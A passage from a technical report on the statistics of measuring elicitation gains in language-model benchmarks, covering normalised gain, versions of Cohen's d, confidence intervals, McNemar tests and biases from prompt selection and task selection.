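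Corrections to the test further complicate the FrontierMath series. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* cites an original estimate that 7% of the problems had errors. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Some of the points that models had yet to gain in 2025 were therefore probably unattainable. If a fifth of the problems had been unsolvable as marked, g for the step from 24% to 40.7% would be 0.30 instead of 0.22. Part of the final rise to 94% may also come from the corrections, and neither g nor d can separate their effect from real improvement.

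Tier 4, the hardest section of FrontierMath, has 43 problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on it, which leaves about one problem unsolved. If better elicitation were then tried, g would be 1 if the model solved the last problem, 0 if the score stayed the same, and −1 if the model solved one problem fewer.

GPT-6 Astra starts near zero on a newer test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave five models 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per conjecture. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures (3%), and the other four models settled none. If better elicitation enabled GPT-6 Astra to settle one more, g would be 0.015 and d would be 0.08. Solving its one remaining problem on Tier 4 would give a g of 1 and a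 d of 0.22.

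## What the standard deviation means when a language model is tested

Testing a single language model doesn't produce a spread of scores across students, as testing a class does, so an evaluator who calculates Cohen's d has to choose another source of variation: single attempts, tasks, whole runs of the benchmark, or different models. This choice, called the unit of analysis, can change d more than tenfold while the pass rates stay the same.

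### One gain and four values of d

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran several models 64 times on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. GPT-4o was right in 38.16% of attempts, and a version with web search was right in 63.54%. The gain is 25.4 points and g is 0.41. The paper doesn't report d, but its results are detailed enough to calculate it for all four units.

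| Scores that vary | Standard deviation | d | What d compares the gain with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | 48 points | 0.52 | Differences between single results, due to both difficulty and luck |
| Tasks, each averaged over 64 attempts | 42 points | 0.61 | Differences in difficulty between tasks |
| Models | 16 points | 1.6 | Differences between the eight set-ups in the study |
| Whole runs of the 50 questions | 3.6 points | 7.0 | Luck that changes from one run to the next |

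All the earlier values of d for benchmarks used single attempts. With one attempt per task, as on benchmarks A and B, the attempt and the task are the same unit. When each task has many attempts and the task is the unit, a d of 1 means that elicitation raised the average pass rate as much as replacing every task with one a standard deviation easier.

A d based on whole runs helps an evaluator judge whether the gain would recur if the same test were repeated, but not whether it would carry over to other tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* accepts considering only the test's own questions for a driving test whose questions are published, but points out that most benchmarks are meant to measure a wider ability.

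Models are the closest match to students. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also treats the system as the thing being measured, and argues that earlier studies that measured the test item were answering a question about annotation quality. But d then depends on which models the evaluator includes, just as a class's d depends on who enrols. If Mustahsan and colleagues had tested only the five set-ups that scored above 60%, the standard deviation would have been 6 points and d would have been 4.3.

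### Three versions of d on benchmark A

After choosing a unit, an evaluator has to choose a formula. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, complains that researchers use the name "Cohen's d" for several different calculations. These are the common calculations when each task is attempted once.

| Version | Standard deviation used | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
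|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled d | Both sets of scores combined | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Glass's delta | Baseline scores only | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| d_z | Each task's change in score | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The three versions agree on benchmark B, but on benchmark A they range from small to large by Cohen's labels.

Lakens recommends Glass's delta when the treatment may have changed the spread of the scores as well as their average. The spread on benchmark A doubled, but that follows from the rise in the pass rate and is not further evidence of what elicitation did. Glass's delta is also very sensitive to small changes in a baseline pass rate near zero. If the model had solved one task at baseline instead of two, delta would have been 1.44 and pooled d 0.69. If it had solved three, delta would have been 0.66 and pooled d 0.49.

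For d_z, the evaluator subtracts each task's first score from its second. On benchmark A, with nine tasks newly solved and one lost, these changes have a standard deviation of 0.46. For pass/fail tasks attempted once,

d_z = gain / √(share of tasks that changed − gain²)

so d_z depends on how many tasks the model lost as well as on the totals. With eight newly solved tasks and none lost, it would have been 0.50. With ten newly solved and two lost, it would have been 0.39. The model would have gone from 2 to 10 tasks in both cases.

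Whether d_z is larger or smaller than pooled d depends mainly on the correlation between the first and second scores. According to Lakens, when the two sets of scores have equal spread, d_z is larger if the correlation is above 0.5 and smaller if it is below. Psychologists often see correlations much higher than 0.5, because a person who responds quickly in one condition usually does so in the other. In an example from *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, the average reaction time of ten people differs by 17 milliseconds between two conditions. Pooled d is 0.31, but d_z is 0.96, because the difference was similar for most of the ten. The correlation is only 0.13 on benchmark A and 0.46 on B. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that the differences between two models' scores usually have about the same variance as one model's scores when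 the models have similar accuracy, so d_z and pooled d should often be close, as they are on B.

Lakens recommends d_z for working out how many observations a study needs, because multiplying d_z by the square root of the number of pairs gives the statistic for a paired t-test. Critics say d_z exaggerates the size of an effect, because a high correlation between the paired scores makes a change easier to detect without making it larger.

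Another version corrects d_z for the correlation. Nissen and colleagues say it is always larger than pooled d when the two differ, while Lakens calls it the more conservative choice. For the formula both papers print, Lakens is right whenever the correlation is positive. This version gives 0.57 on benchmark A.

### Several attempts at each task

Evaluators often run each task several times and average the results to reduce the effect of luck. This usually raises d, even if the model's true pass rates are the same.

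*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of scores into two parts, one from differences in difficulty between questions and one from random variation between attempts at the same question. Averaging K attempts per question divides the second part by K and does not change the first. The gain stays the same on average, but the standard deviation falls, so d rises.

Psychologists have the same problem. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, reanalysed an experiment in which 1,020 people had to recognise 420 words. People responded about 16 milliseconds faster when a similar string of letters had flashed up just before the word. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of single responses gives a d of 0.087. d rose to 0.19 when they averaged each person's responses over 20 words, and to 0.87 when they averaged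 over all 420. They concluded that readers can't compare published effect sizes without knowing how many observations went into each average.

For a benchmark, the size of the increase depends on the share of the variance that comes from task difficulty. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation. If it is ρ both before and after elicitation, then

d with K attempts = d with one attempt / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

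The table applies this to benchmark A, assuming that the true pass rates are 5% and 25%.

| Share of variance due to difficulty | One attempt | Five attempts | Very many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all tasks equally hard) | 0.58 | 1.30 | no limit |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 1 (the model always or never solves each task) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In the top row, every task has a 5% chance of success at baseline, so the tasks' scores differ only by luck. Averaging five attempts per task divides the standard deviation of the scores by √5 and multiplies d by the same factor. In the bottom row, all five attempts at a task have the same result, so averaging them changes neither the standard deviation nor d.

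Real benchmarks fall in between. Mustahsan and colleagues measured a share of 0.71 for GPT-4o on FRAMES. They also tested the web-search version of GPT-4o on the 26 hardest questions of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that can need long sequences of tool use. It succeeded in 6.6% of attempts, and the share was 0.30, so averaging affected d more than on FRAMES. GPT-5 succeeded in 44.2% of attempts at the same GAIA questions. Cohen's d between the two models was 0.96 for single attempts and 1.26 for task averages.

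Five attempts are too few to measure the share well, because some luck remains in each task's average and looks like a difference in difficulty. On those 26 questions, the estimate for GPT-4o fell from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.30 with 64.

The standard deviation also depends on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks each word. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the likeliest word, so in principle it gives the same answer every time. Miller considers true/false questions on which a model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature, the model would get the same half of them right every time. The variance between questions would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the same gain would give a d about 58% as large as one calculated from each question's average score over many attempts at normal temperature.

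The number of attempts does not systematically change g when g is calculated from the total pass rates. More attempts only make those rates more precise. An evaluator who wants a d that doesn't depend on the number of attempts can use the standard deviation of single attempts, √(p(1 − p)).

That formula works for the size of the gain but not for its uncertainty. Miller warns against calculating a standard error as if every attempt were independent, because five attempts at one task share that task's difficulty. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this mistake pseudoreplication. Two hundred attempts at 40 tasks give much less information about other tasks than one attempt at each of 200 tasks.

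### Whole runs and repeated training

Some researchers run the whole benchmark several times and use the standard deviation of the overall scores. This makes d depend on the length of the benchmark, because each overall score is an average over all the questions, and good luck on one question tends to cancel bad luck on another. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows that the variance of the overall scores is the average variance within a question divided by the number of questions. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore halves the standard deviation and doubles d.

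If all of benchmark A's tasks are equally hard and whole runs are the unit, d is 3.7 for 40 tasks, 7.4 for 160 and 14.8 for 640, although the pass rates are 5% and 25% in every case. If the model either always or never solves each task, every run has the same total and d is infinite. Cohen's labels are meaningless for such values, and a d from a benchmark of 40 tasks can't be compared with one from a benchmark of 400.

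Fine-tuning is an exception because some of its random variation affects all the tasks at once. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, can determine a training run's initial settings and the order of its examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed. The scores varied about twice as much as they would have if only the choice of 1,000 test questions had changed. Adding questions can't average out this variation, so if training is repeated for every run, d eventually stops growing as the benchmark gets longer.

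An evaluator should treat each training run as one observation when testing whether a fine-tuning recipe works, and not just whether one fine-tuned model is good. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures the variation between runs as the standard deviation of their final scores, after averaging the last few saved versions of each model. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends at least ten seeds, which few evaluators of large models can afford.

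Similarly, a team needs to test several wordings of "work step by step" to learn about the technique rather than one prompt. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over prompts reduces the error from their wording, but averaging within one design doesn't reduce the error from fixed choices such as the scoring method. The paper recommends reporting how much the result changes when those choices change.

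### A reported d of 10.98

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The prompt contained zero to eight worked examples, each an article with its correct category. Each model classified each article once per prompt, at a temperature of zero.

The scores are macro-averaged F1, where 1 is a perfect score. For each category, F1 combines the share of articles the model assigned to the category that belong there with the share of the category's articles that the model found. The macro average weights all four categories equally.

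| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

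Two of the models did worse with any number of examples than with none. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, from 0.525 to 0.866 with two examples, but lost nearly all of that gain with eight. Dwivedi and Soni report a d of 10.98 for the improvement. They attribute this high value to the large gap between the scores and to "near-zero variance at zero-shot", meaning that the model failed very consistently without examples. They advise readers not to treat the figure as precise.

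Near-zero variance can inflate d. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had models answer the questions from 14 psychology studies as if they were human participants, 1,000 times per set-up. At low temperatures the models gave almost the same answer every time. In 12 cases the effect size exceeded 4, and the largest was 21.6, while none in the human studies exceeded 2. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports the same problem with newer models. In one of its studies, three leading models each had a pair of conditions in which their answers didn't vary at all.

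But Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.525 rules out this explanation, because a model that failed consistently would have scored close to zero. A model that classifies about half the articles correctly has nearly the largest spread that right-or-wrong answers can have. The published 95% interval for the score is correspondingly wide, from 0.461 to 0.589.

This report's reanalysis of Dwivedi and Soni's published scores and intervals treats F1 as roughly the share of articles that the model classified correctly. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the two intervals for Llama 3.1 8B imply standard errors of 0.033 and 0.023, which pool to 0.028. Dividing the gain of 0.341 by the reported d of 10.98 shows that they must have used a divisor of 0.031. But their formula calls for the standard deviation between articles, which would be about 0.43.

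| Model and change in examples | Change in score | Reported d | Divisor implied by reported d | Standard error from intervals | Standard deviation between articles | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0 to 2 | +0.341 | 10.98 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0 to 8 | +0.052 | 2.14 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, 0 to 2 | +0.036 | 1.70 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
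| Llama 3.3 70B, 0 to 2 | −0.272 | 8.1 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.40 | −0.68 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 0 to 1 | −0.182 | 5.3 | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.40 | −0.46 |

In all five rows, the implied divisor is close to a standard error and less than a tenth of the standard deviation between articles. The match is closer for the three gains than for the two declines. For the gains, multiplying the recalculated d by the square root of 200 gives 11.3, 2.2 and 1.7, almost exactly the reported values.

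The way Dwivedi and Soni calculated the intervals may explain this. They used bootstrapping, drawing 200 articles at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and scoring the model again, 10,000 times. The standard deviation of those 10,000 scores is a standard error. A program that used it instead of the spread between articles would produce values of d like the reported ones. If so, testing 800 articles would have doubled d to about 22, even if the scores had stayed the same.

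Dwivedi and Soni shuffled Gemini's answers between the two prompts to test whether its gain could be due to chance, and got a p-value of 0.23. With two sets of 200 results, a d of 0.12 would be 1.2 standard errors from zero and give a p-value of about 0.22, close to their 0.23. If d were really 1.70, it would be 17 standard errors from zero, and chance would practically never produce it. For GPT-4o-mini, a d of 0.16 implies a p-value of about 0.12, which is also what they report.

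The correction matters most for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini. Dwivedi and Soni call any d above 1.2 very large and any below 0.2 negligible, so both models would drop from the top category to the bottom one on their scale. The gain for Llama 3.1 8B is still large, at d = 0.80.

### Why the baseline was low

Dwivedi and Soni also found a fault in their scoring. Llama 3.3 70B often added an explanation to its answer, and the first version of the program that read the answers couldn't find the category in many of them. With five examples in the prompt, the program failed on 76% of the answers and the score was 0.256. A corrected program failed on 2%, and the score rose to 0.785. (The cause of the fault isn't clear. The first program, as the paper prints it, would have found the category in the paper's own example of an answer that it missed.)

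If someone mistook this correction for elicitation, they would report a g of 0.71 and a d of about 1.25, using the standard deviation between articles, even though the model's answers had not changed.

Llama 3.1 8B genuinely improved when given two worked examples, and its g is almost the same, 0.72. Dwivedi and Soni think that this model could already classify the articles and needed the examples mainly to learn the answer format. If so, its low baseline was also mostly due to format, though here the prompt fixed the problem and the scoring program stayed the same. A model that had instead learned to tell business news from world news could have produced the same two scores, and therefore the same g and d.

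Evaluators can tell these cases apart only by looking at the answers. Dwivedi and Soni recommend publishing with every score the share of answers the scoring program couldn't read, and checking a sample of the raw answers by hand, especially when the prompt is long.

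## How far a gain on a few dozen tasks can be trusted

A model with a 5% chance of solving each of 40 tasks solves two on average, but it solves none about 13% of the time and four or more about 14% of the time. The next table keeps benchmark A's later score at 10 of 40 and varies only the baseline. Ten tasks change their result in every column.

| | 0 of 40 at baseline | 2 of 40 (benchmark A) | 4 of 40 |
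|---|---|---|---|
| Newly solved / lost | 10 / 0 | 9 / 1 | 8 / 2 |
| Percentage-point gain | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Normalised gain, g | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Cohen's d | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Fold change | infinite | 5 | 2.5 |

From the first column to the last, g falls by a third, d falls by half, and fold change drops from infinity to 2.5. The same model could produce any of these baselines by chance, and this variation affects g the least.

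### Intervals for paired results

A 95% interval for each measure shows how much of this luck a result could contain. Since g is the proportion by which failures fell, its interval comes from the ratio of later failures to earlier ones. The steps for benchmark A are:

1. Divide the later failures by the earlier ones: 30/38 = 0.789.
2. Take the natural logarithm, which is −0.236.
3. Find the standard error of that logarithm. For paired results it is √(tasks that changed / (earlier failures × later failures)), or √(10 / (38 × 30)) = 0.094.
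4. Go 1.96 standard errors to each side, from −0.420 to −0.053.
5. Undo the logarithm, which gives failure ratios from 0.66 to 0.95.
6. Subtract these from 1. The interval for g runs from about 0.05 to 0.34.

The same steps give an interval for fold change, with successes in place of failures and no subtraction at the end. The standard error is √(10 / (2 × 10)) = 0.71, more than seven times as large as the one for failures, because the baseline has only two successes. The interval around the fold change of 5 runs from about 1.25 to 20.

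The gain and the standard deviation used to calculate d are both uncertain. The delta method accounts for both uncertainties by estimating how far a formula's result moves when its inputs move slightly.

| | Benchmark A | 95% interval | Benchmark B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gain | 20 | 6 to 34 | 12.5 | −3 to 28 |
| Normalised gain, g | 0.21 | 0.05 to 0.34 | 0.25 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
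| Cohen's d | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.97 | 0.25 | −0.07 to 0.58 |
| Fold change | 5 | 1.25 to 20 | 1.25 | 0.93 to 1.67 |

B has the higher g, but the evidence that elicitation had any effect is much weaker for B than for A, because every interval for B includes "no change" and every interval for A excludes it.

The two measures rank A and B in opposite orders, and 40 tasks are too few to establish either ranking. B's g is 0.04 higher than A's, with an interval for the difference from −0.28 to 0.36. A's d is 0.33 higher than B's, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.83. An evaluator should treat the choice between the two elicitation methods as open, whichever measure they prefer.

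The approximations behind these intervals improve as the counts grow. The interval for A's g uses 38 and 30 failures, so it is more dependable than the one for fold change, which uses two and ten successes. If the baseline were zero, the fold-change formula would divide by zero, but g would still have an interval, from 0.10 to 0.37.

### Hedges's correction

To correct the slight upward bias of d in small samples, the statistician Larry Hedges proposed multiplying it by

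1 − 3 / (4 × (number of scores − 2) − 1)

With 40 scores before elicitation and 40 after, the factor is 1 − 3/311, or 0.990. Multiplying by it lowers Benchmark A's d from 0.583 to 0.578, a change far smaller than the width of its interval.

Hedges's g, the corrected value of d that researchers sometimes treat as the remedy for small studies, doesn't help with scores near the floor, because the correction factor depends only on the number of scores. (It is unrelated to normalised gain, which is also written g.) The values of d for baselines of 0, 2 and 4 become 0.81, 0.58 and 0.40, in the same proportions as before.

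Hedges's correction also assumes that scores are normally distributed, so their spread doesn't depend on their average. Pass/fail scores don't meet this assumption even with 4,000 tasks, when the correction factor is almost exactly 1, because their spread depends on the pass rate.

### A test that uses only the tasks that changed

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain a gain between two sets of pass/fail results on the same tasks. If elicitation had no effect, a task whose result changed would be as likely to go from pass to fail as from fail to pass. On benchmark A, ten tasks changed, and only one went from pass to fail. If each change were a fair coin toss, the chance of at most one loss in ten would be 11 in 1,024. Doubling this to allow for equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.02.

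On benchmark B, results changed on 11 tasks, and three of those changes were losses. The same calculation gives a p-value of 0.23, so chance could easily explain the gain.

Tasks whose outcome didn't change don't affect the p-value. Adding 100 impossible tasks to benchmark A would leave it at 0.02, although g and d would fall sharply. The test also works with a baseline of zero, where ten newly solved tasks and no losses give a p-value of 0.002. With eight newly solved and two lost, as in the last column of the first table, the p-value is 0.11, so two extra baseline successes would have made benchmark A's fairly clear result inconclusive.

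The exact McNemar test is too cautious. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated the false-alarm rates of several versions of the test across 9,595 combinations of sample size and success rate. With 35 to 60 pairs, the exact test at the 5% level had an average false-alarm rate of only 2.1%, when up to 5% is allowed, so it misses real effects that a better test would find.

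They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the p-value. Its false positive rate averaged 3.7% for the same sample sizes and did not exceed 5% in any combination. The mid-p value is 0.012 for benchmark A and 0.15 for B.

One medical example looks much like results on a hard benchmark. Of 21 children, two had overreactive airways before a stem cell transplant and eight had them afterwards, with seven new cases and one recovery. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039, so only the second falls below the usual 0.05 threshold. *TRIAGE*, guidance on evaluating clinical AI, notes that researchers often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples.

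Even if the model still solves every task it solved before elicitation, it must solve at least six new ones for the p-value to fall below 0.05 on the exact test, or five on the mid-p version. A gain of four tasks on a 40-task benchmark therefore can't reach significance on either test.

### The argument over the textbook interval

The usual confidence interval for a single pass rate relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent scores follows a roughly normal curve. Miller recommended this interval for language model evaluations in 2024. He also asked evaluators to report a standard error with every score, compare models question by question, and use an adjusted standard error when questions come in related groups. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the ordinary one.

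Bowyer and colleagues replied in 2025 that the theorem is safe to use with thousands of questions but not with tens or hundreds. They tested this on simulated results, for which the true pass rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results from each, for benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate (its coverage).

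With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time on average. That shortfall is modest, so the paper's description of it as "fairly catastrophic" is too strong for benchmarks of that size. But the average covers pass rates from the whole scale, and the method does much worse for pass rates near zero.

The textbook standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is least reliable when a model scores zero. The standard error is then also zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the model could never succeed. For a true success rate of 5% on 40 tasks, the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only 87% of the time, and nearly all the misses occur when the baseline score is zero. Bowyer and colleagues also found intervals that collapsed or extended beyond the possible range of scores in real results, including those from a 20-question test of tool use.

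The Wilson interval is one of two recommended alternatives for a single pass rate. It is centred on the pass rate you would get by adding about two successes and two failures, so its width never shrinks to zero. It runs from 0% to 8.8% for 0 of 40, and from 1.4% to 16.5% for 2 of 40. With 40 tasks and a true rate of 5%, the interval contains the true rate 95% of the time.

The Bayesian interval uses a prior that treats every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This is an odd assumption for a benchmark designed to be hard, but it matters little here. The interval is 0.1% to 8.6% for 0 passes out of 40, and 1.5% to 16.5% for 2 out of 40.

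### Comparing two scores without the theorem

Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired comparisons draws 10,000 random combinations of an earlier pass rate, a later pass rate and a correlation between them. It weights each combination by how probable it makes the observed counts of tasks solved both times, only before, only after and never. It then redraws combinations in proportion to their weights, and the middle 95% of the gains in the redrawn set form the interval. An evaluator can also calculate g or fold change from each redrawn pair of rates and take the middle 95% of those values as its interval.

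When the baseline is zero, a Bayesian interval for fold change is finite but can be too wide to be informative. For a rise from 0 to 10 tasks solved out of 40, drawing the two rates independently from their posteriors under uniform priors gives an interval from about 3 to about 400. The upper limit depends almost entirely on how much weight the prior gives to baseline rates below 0.1%, because 40 failures provide very little evidence about rates that low.

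Non-Bayesian intervals for the odds ratio have the same weakness, and can even be infinitely wide. When Bowyer and colleagues compared two simulated models, the standard exact method gave an infinite interval in 6.5% of cases with 30 questions and 1.9% with 100. The simulated pass rates ranged across the whole scale, so infinite intervals should be more common on very hard benchmarks, where pass rates are low.

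Later researchers have mostly accepted the warning but disagreed about the remedy. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) adopts the uniform prior and proves that the resulting estimates rank models in the same order as plain averages, so evaluators can use it without changing the order of a leaderboard.

The most thorough follow-up, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), compares many interval methods on simulated benchmarks of 15 to 100 items. Seven of its 12 simulated pass rates for single scores were at most 10% or at least 90%, which makes it a harsher and more relevant test for elicitation studies than drawing rates evenly from 0% to 100%.

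| Number of items | Coverage of textbook 95% interval | Coverage of Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 95% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% |

Arawjo also warns against bootstrapping, the redrawing method that Dwivedi and Soni used for their intervals. With 30 paired pass/fail items, the simplest bootstrap interval contained the true value 76% of the time, and no version reached 95% even with 100 items. Bootstrapping can't help when the model solved nothing at baseline, because every redrawn baseline is also zero.

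For paired pass/fail results, Arawjo prefers an interval by Bonett and Price to the Bayesian one from Bowyer and colleagues. In its worst simulated condition, the Bonett–Price interval had 91.7% coverage, against 89.0% for the Bayesian interval, and it produced fewer false positives (1.2% against 2.3%). These differences are small and come from only 300 simulated datasets per condition, and the Bayesian method detected real effects slightly more often. Either interval is a sound choice for 40 tasks.

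The Bonett–Price interval is much simpler to calculate. The evaluator adds one to the count of newly solved tasks, one to the count of lost tasks and two to the total, then applies the textbook formula for a paired gain. Benchmark A's gain becomes 19 points, with an interval from 4 to 34, and B's becomes 12, with an interval from −5 to 28. The conclusions don't change, but these limits are safer to publish.

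Related tasks are a harder problem. If the 40 tasks come from eight software projects, a model that finds one project easy will probably pass several of its tasks together, so the results contain less information than results from 40 unrelated tasks. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals with the right coverage at every size.

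NIST, the US standards institute, recommends mixed models, which Greenwood and Jesse used. It tested the method on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. An evaluator with one language model and a few dozen tasks has much less data, and Arawjo considers small samples hard to analyse this way.

### How many tasks a gain needs

Miller's paper also gives a formula for planning an evaluation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the 5% significance level, the number of tasks must be about

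7.85 × (variance of the tasks' changes in score) / gain²

which is the same as 7.85 divided by the square of d_z, the version of d based on each task's change. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000.

A benchmark with a few dozen tasks can detect only large gains. Detecting a true effect as large as the one observed on benchmark A would take about 41 tasks, and detecting one as large as B's would take about 130. B's result is therefore consistent with both a useless method and a fairly good one. Evaluators should calculate how many tasks they need before the test, using the smallest gain they care about rather than an observed gain, which is partly luck.

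Attempting each task several times helps up to a point, because it doesn't remove the differences between tasks. In Miller's example of 198 questions of widely varying difficulty, going from one attempt per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gain from 13 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, with 40 tasks it would fall from 30 points to 17.

Comparing results task by task also reduces the number of tasks needed, though by less on hard benchmarks. Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needs less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. (It attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose formula already assumes pairing.) The saving grows with the correlation between the two sets of scores. Pairing cuts the number of tasks needed by 46% for a result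 like B's but by only 11% for one like A's, because a model that solves almost nothing at baseline has few successes to repeat.

Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut for planning a study with Cohen's h, the version of d for pass rates. The shortcut multiplies the sample size from an ordinary calculator by one minus the correlation. With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala tried, this gives about half the correct number. For pass rates of 60% and 65% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 questions when the study needs 1,028.

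### The best of 20 useless prompts

All these intervals and tests assume that the evaluator tried only one elicitation method. In practice, people try many prompts and report the best score, which is high partly because of luck.

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, none of which changes the model's 5% chance of solving each of 40 tasks. With a typical prompt, the model solves two tasks. With the best of the 20, it typically solves five, and about a quarter of the time it solves six or more. Five successes look like a 2.5-fold gain over the true rate of 2 in 40.

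The size of the error depends on both the measure and the baseline. The next table compares this with 20 useless prompts on a benchmark where the model has a 50% chance of solving each task.

| | True rate 5% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number solved, of 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Typical best of 20 prompts | 5 | 26 |
| Percentage-point gain | 7.5 | 15 |
| Fold change | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Normalised gain, g | 0.08 | 0.30 |
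| Cohen's d | 0.27 | 0.31 |

Near the floor, selection inflates fold change greatly but g very little. In the middle of the scale, it produces a g of 0.30 without any real improvement, more than benchmark B's 0.25. Luck would matter less on a real benchmark where the model always solves some tasks and never solves others, because only results on the remaining tasks can vary between prompts.

If 20 useless methods each had an independent 5% chance of passing a test, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass. The Bonferroni correction makes the test stricter by multiplying each p-value by the number of methods tried. After this correction, Benchmark A's exact p-value of 0.021 would remain below 0.05 if its prompt were the better of two, but not if it were the best of three.

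Arawjo recommends widening intervals with the Šidák correction, so that all the intervals contain their true values at once 95% of the time. If A's prompt were one of 20, the interval for its gain would run from −4 to 42 points. Corrections also affect conclusions on much larger tests. When Chandrahas reanalysed a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between models next to each other in the ranking weren't significant after correction.

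Correcting for the number of prompts tried raises the threshold for statistical significance, but the best prompt's score is still inflated. A fair estimate requires new results that weren't used to choose the prompt. Running it again on the same 40 tasks removes the effect of lucky attempts, but doesn't show whether the prompt happens to suit those tasks, for example because it mentions a file format that several of them use. Held-out tasks, which the evaluator sets aside before trying any prompts, address both problems.

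With only 40 tasks, holding some out leaves few for choosing a prompt or for scoring it. One compromise is to choose the best prompt on 20 tasks and score it on the other 20, then swap the halves and combine the two scores. The best prompt may differ between the halves, so the combined score measures how well this way of choosing prompts works, which is often what the evaluator wants to know. The same precautions apply to fine-tuning when someone picks the best of several training runs, or the best saved version of one run, by its benchmark score.

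### Tasks chosen because the model failed them

Luck can also affect which tasks the evaluator chooses. A natural way to build a hard benchmark is to run a model on many candidate tasks and keep the ones it fails. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, so the model will do better on a second run even if nothing has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose that a model has no chance of solving half of the candidate tasks and a 40% chance of solving each of the rest. It attempts every candidate once, and the evaluator keeps 40 of the tasks it failed. The recorded baseline is zero, but the model has a 40% chance of solving each of about 15 of the kept tasks, so a second run with the same prompt would solve about six of the 40.

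If the evaluator changed the prompt between the two runs, those six successes would look like the result of elicitation. g would be 0.15, d would be 0.59 and the fold change would be infinite. McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.03. But the test assumes that chance produces gains and losses equally often, and a set of tasks chosen because they all start as failures can produce only gains.

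Requiring more failures before keeping a task reduces the problem. If the evaluator kept only tasks that the model had failed five times, the model would solve about one of 40 such tasks on a sixth attempt. A simpler remedy is to discard the results used to choose the tasks and run a new baseline. Another is to choose the tasks with one model and measure elicitation on a different one, though the same tasks may be hard for two models trained on similar data.

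Choosing tasks by their gain causes a related bias. A benchmark that keeps only tasks on which the method made a difference, as SkillsBench does, will include some where the difference was due to luck. New runs on the selected tasks would remove the part of the gain that came from luck.

### Repeated baselines

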